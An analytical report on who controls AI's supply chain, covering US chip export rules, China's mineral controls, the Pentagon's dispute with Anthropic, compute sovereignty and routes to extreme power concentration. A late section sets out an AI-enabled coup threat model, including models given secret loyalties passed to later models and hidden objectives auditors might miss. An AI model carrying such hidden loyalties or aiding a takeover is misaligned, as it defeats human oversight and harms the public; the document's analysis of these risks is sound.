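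The US rule on remote access to GPUs requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

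That limit is low for a leading developer. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much computing in December 2025, but a small Chinese company could still rent enough for many ordinary products. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected data centres, because the rule counts them together.

The US government cannot easily take back chips that are already abroad, but it can block further exports. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, and otherwise "face future export restrictions". This threat works best against growing companies, which need new chips every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about earlier deployments open to legal challenge.

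The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be sent on to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transactions.

### What the chip controls have achieved

Export controls have probably limited the amount of computing in China more than the quality of Chinese models. The United States had far more advanced AI computing than China in 2025, partly because American companies spent more. Chinese open-weight models have still stayed within months of the leading models. This could happen even if the controls partly worked, because staying close behind the leaders takes less computing than developing the most advanced models first.

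Many restricted chips also reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, about four-fifths of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's own data, and smuggled chips are hard to count, but even half that amount could support a major developer.

The controls cost American companies sales in China, and the November rule has extended the losses to other countries. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators get licences.

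The export controls have also encouraged China to replace foreign technology with its own. China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei and SMIC customers who could not freely buy something better. EUV machines remain the hardest part to replace.

If China can buy H200s, its developers get more computing power now, but its chipmakers lose sales that would pay for better products. A strict ban leaves developers with less computing power now but gives chipmakers those sales. The better choice depends on whether the next few years matter more than the longer term. A government that expects AI to become decisive before China can make its own EUV machines has good reason to prefer the ban.

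SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by training more models in China and using foreign data centres to answer users. This would increase demand for Chinese chips, and probably for smuggled ones.

### China's controls on minerals

China's power over minerals comes more from direct trade between countries than from a network. The United States needs gallium, China produces nearly all of it, and buyers cannot quickly find another source. Akimitsu traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence.

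In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and for germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials used in cutting tools. It also tightened checks on graphite exports. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

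In October 2025, China borrowed the method the United States uses with TSMC and announced export rules that would apply to factories outside its borders. Some foreign products would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended these rules the next month, until 10 November 2026, but kept the April licence requirements.

China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States in November 2025. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the suspension will now last until 27 January 2027. The suspension leaves the 2023 licensing rules in place. A separate ban on exports to American military users or for military purposes remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export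 control on strategic metals* (2026).

The ban had no obvious effect on AI production. It was in force for about 11 months, while the world's most advanced AI data centres were expanding rapidly. It covered exports to the United States, but most accelerators come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Cutting off those factories would have been far more dangerous, though it would also have threatened China's own supply of electronics.

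China seems to have gained more from its mineral controls in negotiations. In the same month that China suspended the ban, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended American export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The gallium controls alone probably did not win this concession, because China's rare-earth controls threatened a much wider range of industries and the two countries were also negotiating over tariffs.

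China has extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports by only two months. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the extension's timing roughly matches the current trade truce. A short suspension lets China threaten to restore the ban at the next round of talks. It may also discourage investors from building refineries elsewhere, because cheap Chinese gallium is available again. American companies would be wise to build up stocks while exports are allowed.

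The ban probably cost China little in lost sales, because the gallium market is tiny. It hurt China more by giving buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. This matters more for gallium than for rare earths, because buyers could replace Chinese gallium much sooner.

Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters which found that a supplier's failure hurts its customers most when the product is specialised and hard to replace. By that standard, American and allied control of chipmaking gives stronger long-term leverage than China's mineral controls, though those controls can still do serious damage for a few years, which is enough to affect a trade negotiation.

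### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments have also tried to control models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule included controls on the weights of advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category it had created for model weights. The United States therefore controls AI exports mainly through chips.

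The Pentagon used its position as a customer to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of defence contracts.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court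 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government treats the developer's power to direct its model as a danger to the customer. The same reasoning could apply to any company that can change a closed model or refuse certain requests. The Pentagon could avoid much of this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model might be less capable.

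The designation can make Anthropic lose business for keeping its limits, but it does not let the Pentagon decide how the company trains Claude. Anthropic has many other customers, so the effect may be greater on developers that depend on defence work, since they now know they could lose their contracts by insisting on similar limits. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot about how AI could concentrate power.

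The California ruling shows that American courts can limit this kind of pressure. Export controls face fewer legal obstacles, and the foreign companies they affect have little say in how the US government writes them.

### Compute sovereignty and the case of Brazil

Many governments want computing that no foreign power can take away. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this goal into three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which supply the accelerators.

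Researchers who studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market found 132 cloud regions with AI accelerators in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A cloud region is a cluster of large, connected data centres. American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere. These figures count regions of any size and leave out smaller local providers.

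Brazil does well only on the first level:

| Level | Brazil's position in the study |
|---|---|
| Territory | The only South American country with an AI cloud region |
| Ownership | Foreign, because all nine cloud companies are American, Chinese or European |
| Chips | Foreign, with Nvidia supplying most of the accelerators in the study |

Brazil can regulate and tax the data centres on its territory and decide whether to connect them to the grid. An American cloud company there still has to obey American demands for data, and the accelerators come from suppliers that Brazil does not control.

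The November rule makes it harder for Brazil to move up to the second level. A Brazilian company that wants advanced accelerators for its own data centre now needs an American licence, while a qualifying American company can import them to Brazil without one. The rule's stated purpose is to keep chips from reaching China, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Brazilian ones.

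Brazil has some room to bargain because both American and Chinese companies want foreign customers. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2023) examines how other countries divide their connections between the United States and China. Using a Chinese cloud would make Brazil less dependent on the United States but more dependent on China, which also has a record of using its position for security purposes. Chinese providers may also have fewer good chips to offer as American controls tighten.

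Technology companies now sell "sovereign" AI services to governments that depend on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase local control over computing and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign companies rather than end it. If Brazil bought Nvidia chips for a state-owned data centre, for example, it would own the computers but still need American permission to replace them.

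Brookings (2026) argues that countries should aim for "managed interdependence" instead of complete self-sufficiency. They would identify their dependence at each layer, use several suppliers and make it easier to move work between them. This would protect Brazil fairly well against a single cloud company raising its prices or cutting off service. It would help much less against a US export ban, because the ban could apply to all American suppliers at once.

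## Other accounts of where control over AI lies

Some writers look beyond energy, compute and models to explain who controls AI. Some add data and skilled people to these three layers. Others focus mainly on who owns the machines or who can reach the public. Money and the law also give control, as cloud contracts and export rules show. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they often explain different things, such as what it takes to build a good model or which companies profit from it.

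### Data, algorithms and computing power

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in 2020 by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, Ben Buchanan explains that machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, calls these three ingredients the AI triad. OpenAI's GPT-3 needed all three. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it on powerful computers for days.

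A stack shows who supplies whom, while the triad shows what goes into a model. The triad's ingredients can partly replace each other. A better algorithm can do the same job with fewer chips, although no algorithm lets a chip run without electricity. When handling a million tokens of text, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4-Pro model needs 27% of the calculations per token that the older V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for interim results, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If calculation were the only limit, the same chips could process about 3.7 times as many tokens (1 / 0.27). The saving is smaller for short texts.

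Buchanan thought some of the three ingredients were more useful for control than others. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, also published in 2020, in Foreign Affairs, he argued that policymakers were neglecting compute, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations". China already did well in data and algorithms. In 2022, the US government began restricting chip exports to China.

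In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan adds that a lead in compute only gives its holder more time. He describes three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in national security. Compute helps most with the first. He points out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany used it better at the start of the Second World War. He also names energy as an area of competition, which brings his account closer to the stack.

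Data holders have the most power before anyone else has a copy of their data. A publisher can refuse to license its archive, and a hospital can keep its records private, but neither can remove its data from a model already trained on it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* reports that the supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking as rights-holders restrict its use for training. This could favour companies that collected their data early or can afford licences. But no data holder has a position like ASML's, because developers can usually train on something else.

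### Who owns the infrastructure

The AI Now Institute's account centres on companies. In the institute's 2023 guide, *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West describe compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They argue that this concentration affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. They are most concerned that it adds to the economic and political power of companies that already dominate the technology industry.

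An AI start-up usually has to get computing credits from a large technology firm or make some other deal with one, because building its own data centre would cost too much. Vipra and Myers West cite a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that many companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute.

Hardware can also influence research. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Researchers long ignored deep neural networks, the basis of today's models, partly because the hardware of the time could not run them well. Vipra and Myers West add that cloud companies have already paid for huge clusters, so they gain when the field keeps building large models. Cloud companies have a weak form of the power to direct. The machines they offer affect which kinds of model researchers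 try, though the companies do not choose a model's answers.

The AI Now Institute's account explains the position of small developers better than that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which can rent from several competing suppliers. The institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) was also too pessimistic about the business. It claimed that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon, but a year later Anthropic had positive cash flow.

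In 2024, David Gray Widder and co-authors disputed the idea that open-weight models offer a way out of this dependence, arguing that systems described as open are often closed in practice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* explains that when a developer publishes its weights but keeps its data secret and trains on computers that few others can afford, outsiders get the finished model but lack the means to make the next one.

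This argument applies more strongly to making models than to using them. A company that has its own copy of an open model, as Airbnb does, gains real independence, although it still relies on someone else to train a better version.

### Shared control of the inputs

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, by Eduardo Garrido-Merchán, focuses more on how communities could govern AI's inputs together. Its June 2026 taxonomy has five layers: energy, compute, data, models, and knowledge with evaluation. The paper combines these with eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in lasting systems for sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation water. For example, members of such systems typically decide who may use the resource, monitor its use and settle disputes. The resulting 40-cell grid shows what an institution shares and how its members govern it.

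The knowledge layer is the most useful addition. It includes benchmarks, which influence what developers try to improve, and the software that most of the field uses. Software can make a chip hard to replace. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a separate version for Huawei's Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that this version rewrites large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. A company that switches to Huawei's chips therefore has to change its software too.

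Garrido-Merchán considers compute the hardest layer to share, because owners can easily meter it and shut people out. Some attempts to share it have partly succeeded. An open scientific collaboration built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer. American and European programmes also offer public computing, but administrators decide who gets it, so users do not govern it. Academic researchers and small firms still have far less compute than frontier developers. The taxonomy shows what shared control could look like, but its examples have little influence over the leading models.

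### Skilled people and access to users

Talent matters more as chips become more expensive, because wasting them costs more. Vipra and Myers West note that getting the most from scarce hardware takes specialised knowledge, much of which is learned through practice and hard to write down. A company cannot own this knowledge as it owns a data centre, because its engineers can resign. This gives engineers some of the power, and they can ask for higher pay or refuse certain work, but they still need someone's chips to train a leading model.

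Distribution, the ability to put a product in front of users, is another possible source of control. *Artificial Power* argues that AI start-ups cannot reach the public on a large scale without the infrastructure of the big technology firms. Its main evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. After a court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked it to make Google sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity showed interest in buying it. A browser's owner can choose the default assistant, and many users never change a default. In September 2025, the court declined to order the sale.

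ChatGPT became the most popular AI assistant even though OpenAI had no browser, phone or social network when it launched the product. This is a strong counterexample to the view that control over AI lies with the companies that own distribution channels. Distribution probably matters more when several assistants are about equally good.

| Account | What it adds to energy, compute and models | What it leaves out | Power it explains best |
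|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's triad | Data and algorithms, which can partly make up for a lack of chips | Who owns the ingredients | To deny, between countries |
| AI Now | The interests and political influence of infrastructure owners | The bargaining power of the largest customers | To charge and to deny |
| Widder and co-authors | The difference between having a model and being able to make one | The independence users gain from having their own copy | To deny, for future models |
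| Commons taxonomy | Data, benchmarks, shared software and rules for joint control | Prices and access to users | To direct, when a community holds it |
| Talent | Skills that are hard to copy | The machines that skilled people need | To charge, through pay, and to direct, through training |
| Distribution | Defaults and existing users | How to build a good model | To charge and to deny, by controlling access to users |

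### DeepSeek: a strong model with limited chips

DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, more than two years after the United States began restricting chip exports to China. It has stayed close to the leaders since. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the company's best model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, ahead of GPT-5.2 and slightly behind GPT-5.4.

The accounts would have led to different expectations:

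- **Energy, compute and models**: A shortage of chips should have kept DeepSeek well behind. It did stay behind, but only by months.
- **The triad**: Good algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips, as they did. But the triad does not specify how much they can make up, so it would also have fitted a much larger gap.
- **AI Now**: A start-up should have struggled to compete with companies that own huge data centres. DeepSeek came close to matching their models.
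- **Widder and co-authors**: Open weights should have spread DeepSeek's models without spreading the ability to make them. This is largely what happened, since companies that use the models still wait for DeepSeek to train the next one.
- **The commons taxonomy**: Openness should have been fragile without shared compute. DeepSeek's recent trouble getting chips supports this.
- **Talent**: A skilled team should have been able to do more with less. This account fits DeepSeek's rise best, but Chinese developers also had help from smuggled chips and distillation, so skill was probably not the whole explanation.
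- **Distribution**: A company without a large platform should have had trouble finding users. DeepSeek avoided this by letting other companies download and offer its models.

The chip shortage has worsened since the November 2026 rule on renting. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas compute to reach about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If 1 million is 30% of the total, Chinese firms together have about 3.3 million H100e, less than twice what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. This total is approximate because it combines estimates from two different organisations.

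DeepSeek cannot easily replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. SMIC, which makes the Chinese chips, is at 98% of capacity. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November is unlikely to help much, because Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance. The Chinese government has made the shortage worse by withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the shipment would have added almost a fifth to the 3.3 million.

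Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) warns that progress at DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors could slow. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. A lag that long would give the accounts that emphasise compute more support than DeepSeek's first two years of fame did. It would also suggest that denying chips to a capable follower slows it but does not stop it.

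### Tencent: many users and a weaker model

More than a billion people use WeChat, the messaging and payments app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent also develops AI models, called Hunyuan, but they have usually trailed the best Chinese models.

If distribution gives control, Tencent should be able to keep its users while offering another company's model. It has done this, beginning in February 2025 with a test of DeepSeek's R1 in WeChat's search. Having users did not give Tencent a leading model of its own, but it made the lack of one less of a disadvantage.

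The stack, the triad and AI Now's account all imply that a chip shortage would hold back Hunyuan. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that reduced access to compute could delay a future version and that "it sets everyone back in China". Under the talent account, Hunyuan's weakness would come from a shortage of the right people. Lau's warning does not rule that out, because it concerns future models and Hunyuan was already behind.

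Tencent can keep running the open DeepSeek model it has, but it may have to wait for a better one if DeepSeek cannot get chips. Widder and co-authors' argument and the commons taxonomy both point to this risk.

AI Now's account fits well with what analysts expect next. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are in the best position because they invested early in data centres in China. He thinks start-ups such as Moonshot are the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent compute from these rivals.

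Tencent has both users and data centres, so it is hard to tell which helps it more. SpaceXAI offers Grok to users of the social network X, but demand for Grok was too low to fill the company's data centres, which suggests that users alone are not enough.

### Does the stack hide loops?

One criticism of depicting the AI supply chain as a stack is that dependence often runs in loops, not just one way from models down to chips and electricity. For example, Nvidia and CoreWeave are each other's customers.

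DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips, and Huawei needs a leading developer to show that its chips can train a good model. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on more Chinese chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips as the main hardware for its next model.

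AI can also improve the way chips are used. Buchanan mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a 23% faster way to do matrix multiplication, one of the main operations in training. The whole training run speeds up by less than that, but a model can still ease a shortage of the chips it runs on. Because of the hardware lottery, today's chips also affect which models researchers build, and those models then affect the next generation of chips.

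The criticism is right about how the industry develops, but the loops take time to have an effect. The chips that DeepSeek is helping to design will not relieve its shortage this winter. A one-way chain is a good description of what happens when a supplier cuts off a customer for six months, but it could be badly wrong over five years, because by then the customer may have helped to create a new supplier.

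A defender of the stack can also reply that a simple order of layers shows which inputs take longest to replace. The order is fairly accurate from models down to lithography, as replacement times rise from months to years.

Electricity does not fit this order, although Huang puts it at the bottom. A site with its own gas turbines can have power within months, while one that relies on the grid may wait for years. The time it takes to replace a layer is therefore a better guide to who can withhold it than the layer's position. Replacement times also change. For example, a successful DeepSeek model trained on Huawei chips would shorten the time China needs to replace Nvidia.

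## From control of AI inputs to control over people

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but it doesn't govern anyone. Controlling a layer of the AI supply chain gives a company power over its customers, which is not enough by itself to give it power over a population.

Scarce inputs have sometimes brought political power. In their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine cite research on ancient metalworking. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could carry them. This elite dominated the battlefield, and they could rule because they fought with the bronze themselves. Ironworking later let states arm much of the population. Power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Control of AI's inputs could similarly concentrate power if AI did the work that rulers now need people to do.

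### What counts as extreme concentration

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Rose Hadshar for an organisation that gives career advice, warns of a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs use a definition with three parts:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. They use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
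3. The result becomes so entrenched that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

By power, Stead and Hobbs mean the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist.

Both definitions are hard to meet. A coup in one country would not meet the first, because no national government makes all the important decisions. A monopoly that overcharges its customers would meet neither. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, is $463 billion, about 0.4% of the $110 trillion world economy.

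### How economic power becomes political

Profits can pay for political influence. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. A company could lobby for rules that keep competitors out, then use the extra profit to lobby for more such rules.

The power to deny access to a layer becomes political when a government depends on that layer. Stead and Hobbs worry that a company supplying indispensable computing or models could dictate terms to the state. The power to direct AI could also influence the public. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers might give answers slightly biased towards the company that trained them, even if nobody intended it.

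This influence is still far from domination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other corrections fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most troubling where people cannot understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate or change provider. Someone whose benefits a government's AI system has stopped, for example, cannot turn to another government, whereas a business that dislikes its chatbot can usually switch to another.

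Stead and Hobbs point to the concentration of chips and data centres, but that concentration is relevant only to the first part of their definition, which is whether a few actors could acquire the power.

### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to take over a state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours describes how a military version could happen:

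1. Armed forces hand more of their work to AI systems.
2. Someone gains control of many of these systems at once. A head of state might have them trained to obey one person instead of the law. A developer might give them a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later models. An attacker might hack them.
3. The group takes over without needing soldiers or officials to cooperate.
4. It stays in power because strikes and uprisings achieve little once machines do the work and the fighting.

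A coup does not need many active participants. Ten soldiers carried out the one in Ghana in 1981, and 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But both coups succeeded only because other forces did not intervene. Plotters with an automated army would have much less to fear from soldiers who changed their minds.

The model is the most important layer here because training lets a developer direct what the model does. A small group would also need a lot of compute to replace a large staff with AI. Auditors could stop a plot by finding a model's hidden loyalty before the armed forces use the model. Military buyers could make a plot harder by using models from several developers, and employees could report a plot. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but these were basic and easy to detect. Auditors with limited access, or with much weaker tools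 than the developer's, might miss objectives that are better hidden.

This route also requires armed forces to automate on a large scale without adequate safeguards. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. Fielding one such system would still fall far short of automating an army. Mature democracies have had almost no coups, although that record comes from a time when plotters needed other people to help carry them out.

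### Losing influence as institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no plotters:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without their labour. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century.
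2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not.
3. People earn a smaller share of income, so their spending has less effect on what the economy produces. Governments collect less tax from them and need fewer of them as soldiers, police and officials.
4. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly depend on AI to draft and explain laws, and ignoring voters costs them less.

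A government could tax AI companies and give people the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Rising wages would not rule this out. In one of their illustrations, wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

The application layer matters most for control over people, because that is where employers and public bodies replace their staff with AI. No single company has to dominate this layer, since thousands of organisations would each direct their own AI systems. Ten competing developers could bring about the same result as one, so low concentration scores would offer little reassurance. Voters and legislators could slow the replacement of staff while governments still need them, but each country would fear falling behind the others.

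*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, which it says share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. There is reason to doubt this assumption, since American towns are already voting to stop data centres, and people who had lost their incomes would have a much stronger motive to interrupt AI's progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-assisted policing could make such resistance harder.

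### Governments that live off AI revenue

Drago and Laine compare the future of AI with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government that lives on oil gains much less from building schools and running fair courts than one that taxes its citizens' work. They call the AI version the "intelligence curse". They expect control of the revenue from AI to fall to AI developers, the states where those developers are based, and the suppliers of raw materials, chips, robots and electricity.

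Such revenue does not determine how a government treats people, as oil states show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world.

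Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that established democracies have a better chance of staying democratic than the word "curse" implies. Drago and Laine are less hopeful about AI, because oil runs out and a state that has it still needs soldiers and officials.

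They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. For that share to reach 30%, Norway's share from oil, corporate tax revenue would have to rise 3.3-fold if other taxes stayed the same:

0.30 / 0.70 × 88.5 ≈ 37.9, and 37.9 / 11.5 ≈ 3.3

A smaller rise would be enough if job losses cut income taxes. The 11.5% covers every kind of company, so AI's current share is far lower.

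This route depends on the power to charge for whichever layer stays scarce. Cheap open-weight models could move profits from developers to chipmakers, but that would not restore displaced workers' wages. A country without a scarce layer would lose taxes on wages and gain little AI revenue to replace them. A legislature that voters can still remove is in the best position to decide who receives the money.

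### Does a divided supply chain protect people?

Several companies and countries can each refuse to supply something that leading AI needs. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* notes that even Washington cannot regulate ASML directly. An optimistic interpretation is that nobody can gain overwhelming AI power without the consent of all these companies and countries.

The number of suppliers that can veto a would-be dictator's plans matters less than how independent their decisions are. Suppose four suppliers are essential, and each has a 30% chance of refusing to help. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If one government can give orders to all four, there is only one decision, and the chance falls back to 30%.

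Suppliers could lose their independence in several ways:

- **Collusion.** The OECD thinks this is less likely at the leading edge, where one firm often has a large lead, and more likely where a few firms sell similar products. Memory-chip makers ran a cartel that led to enforcement action in the 2000s. But the aim of a cartel is higher prices, and agreeing to support a coup would be a very different kind of conspiracy.
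- **Government orders.** In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, the United States puts all its AI development under one classified council because it fears losing to China. Competing American developers then no longer check each other.
- **Purchase.** A supplier that owns part of its customer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, loses money by refusing to supply it. The OECD finds that such stakes are becoming more common, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes worries that deals among the leading companies are creating "kingmakers".

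People within organisations can also limit their leaders by refusing to take part. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of organisations this large have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. Stead and Hobbs add that heads of state and company chiefs have always needed senior colleagues who could remove them. If AI replaces most of these people, ASML and TSMC may still be separate companies in separate countries, but far fewer people inside each could refuse to take part.

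The divided supply chain is a good check on a newcomer that would need years of deliveries. It is a weaker check on the United States, which already has most of the advanced computing and whose allies control much of the rest of the chain. Suppliers may also struggle to withhold chip-design software and intellectual property for long. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* observes that these are easier to transfer than equipment.

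### How quickly a refusal takes effect

| Who refuses | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of EUV machines | Growth in chip production, over several years | Existing factories and installed chips |
| Chip designer or manufacturer | The customer's growth, within months | Installed chips |
| Cloud company | The customer's work on its machines, at once if it breaks the contract | Work on other suppliers' machines |
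| Grid operator | Sites that depend on the grid, at once or when backup power runs out | Sites with their own generators |
| Developer of a closed model | Customers' access, at once | The developer's own use |
| Developer of an open-weight model | New versions | Every copy already downloaded |

The suppliers that are hardest to replace often take the longest to have an effect when they cut off supply. The forum post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* argues that Europe could eventually halt AI chip production by banning exports of ASML's machines and the German optics inside them. Based on Dylan Patel's forecasts, a ban from the start of 2027 would still leave chipmakers with about half to two-thirds of the 700 machines expected by 2030. Withdrawing repairs and spare parts would work faster. According to the post, the machines certainly need some maintenance,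 but it is unclear how much.

Refusing to sell a developer chips works mainly by letting its competitors pull ahead. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, but one cannot buy any more chips and the other doubles its computing power every year. The first still has 84% as much as its rival after three months, 50% after a year and 25% after two years. It can also keep using the models it has already trained.

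A coup might take days or weeks, so only cloud companies, power suppliers and people with access to the machines could interrupt it quickly enough, and they would have to know about it. Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse would take years, so even ASML would have time to act. But suppliers would have little reason to cut off customers who were paying them and breaking no law.

### Remedies at each layer

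| Remedy | Layer | Where it could help most |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting who uses how much compute | Data centres and cloud | Coups |
| Competition rules | Chips, cloud and applications | Companies' influence over governments |
| Public compute | Data centres | Dependence on a few companies |
| Limits on secret internal use | Models | Coups |
| Several competing developers | Models | Coups, and one company's control over AI revenue |

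Reporting compute use would make it harder to assemble a huge AI workforce in secret. Cloud companies could keep the records, check them and enforce limits. But usage figures do not show what a customer's AI is doing, and a government could use them to find and cut off its opponents. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that the same cloud company could enforce a state's export controls or the rules of a community that shares compute. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Sending the records to a legislature and independent auditors as well as the government would reduce this danger if the government could not replace the auditors.

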